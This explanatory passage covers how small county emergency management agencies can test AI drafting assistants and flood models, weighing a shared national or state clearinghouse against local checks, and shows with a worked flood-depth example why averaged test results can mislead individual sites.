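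These limits still allow a county's only emergency manager to use AI to search public records, write exercise scenarios and draft short chapters, where mistakes are easier to find. Agencies this small have the most to gain from AI, so the limits could seem harsh on them. Without AI, they may be left with an outdated plan, which is also dangerous.

### What one test can cover for many counties

If the supplier of a drafting assistant released four versions a year, testing each with 300 questions would take a total of 60 hours a year. A hundred counties testing separately would spend 6,000 hours on the same questions that one shared tester could run in 60.

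Jensen and colleagues recommend a national clearinghouse that would evaluate products independently and publish buyer's guides and model contract language. The National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, proposed something similar for disaster technology in 2007, but the RAND researchers found no prominent clearinghouse for AI products. SAVER, a Department of Homeland Security programme that assesses equipment for emergency responders, is a possible model.

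A shared test can mislead a county whose conditions differ from those at most of the test sites. Suppose a state tests a flood model at 40 sites and finds an average error of 0.4 m. The average is 0.3 m at the 36 sites on open rivers but 1.3 m at the four beside culverts. Tarn's main street runs beside a culvert, so the overall figure would make its manager too confident in the model. The state should publish results for each type of site, and the manager needs to know which type the street resembles. Even then, four sites are weak evidence, and one old watermark on the street could be more informative. A central test also would not reveal that a flood report is missing from Tarn's own files.

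Shared testing also spreads the tester's mistakes. If the state misses a fault, every county may trust the model because the state approved it. Counties should therefore send the results of their local checks back to the state, since the same unexpected result in five counties may reveal a fault that the original test missed.

Jensen and colleagues want technology companies and philanthropic organisations to invest jointly in the clearinghouse and other projects. A clearinghouse that depends on suppliers' money has a reason to soften bad test results, so funders should have no say in which products it tests or what it publishes.

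On balance, small agencies make better use of their limited time by sharing tests of anything that works the same way everywhere, such as an assistant's ability to cite the right page. They still need local checks for flood depths and anything else that varies by place.

States are the obvious choice for the shared work, because the typical state agency has 73 permanent staff and many already share other technology. In the Argonne National Laboratory survey, 70% of state agencies gave local or tribal agencies access to their software for running an emergency operations centre. But only 3% shared AI tools, according to Jensen and colleagues. Many states may not be ready to do so. One official quoted by Haseley, Roy Basu and colleagues (2026), in *National Risk Study 2025*, said "we're still trying to figure out how to even use AI" and added that the state legislature had not yet settled the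 rules.

Twenty small county agencies using the same drafting assistant could split the 300 questions among themselves without waiting for others. Each manager would take 15 questions, which would take 45 minutes per version.
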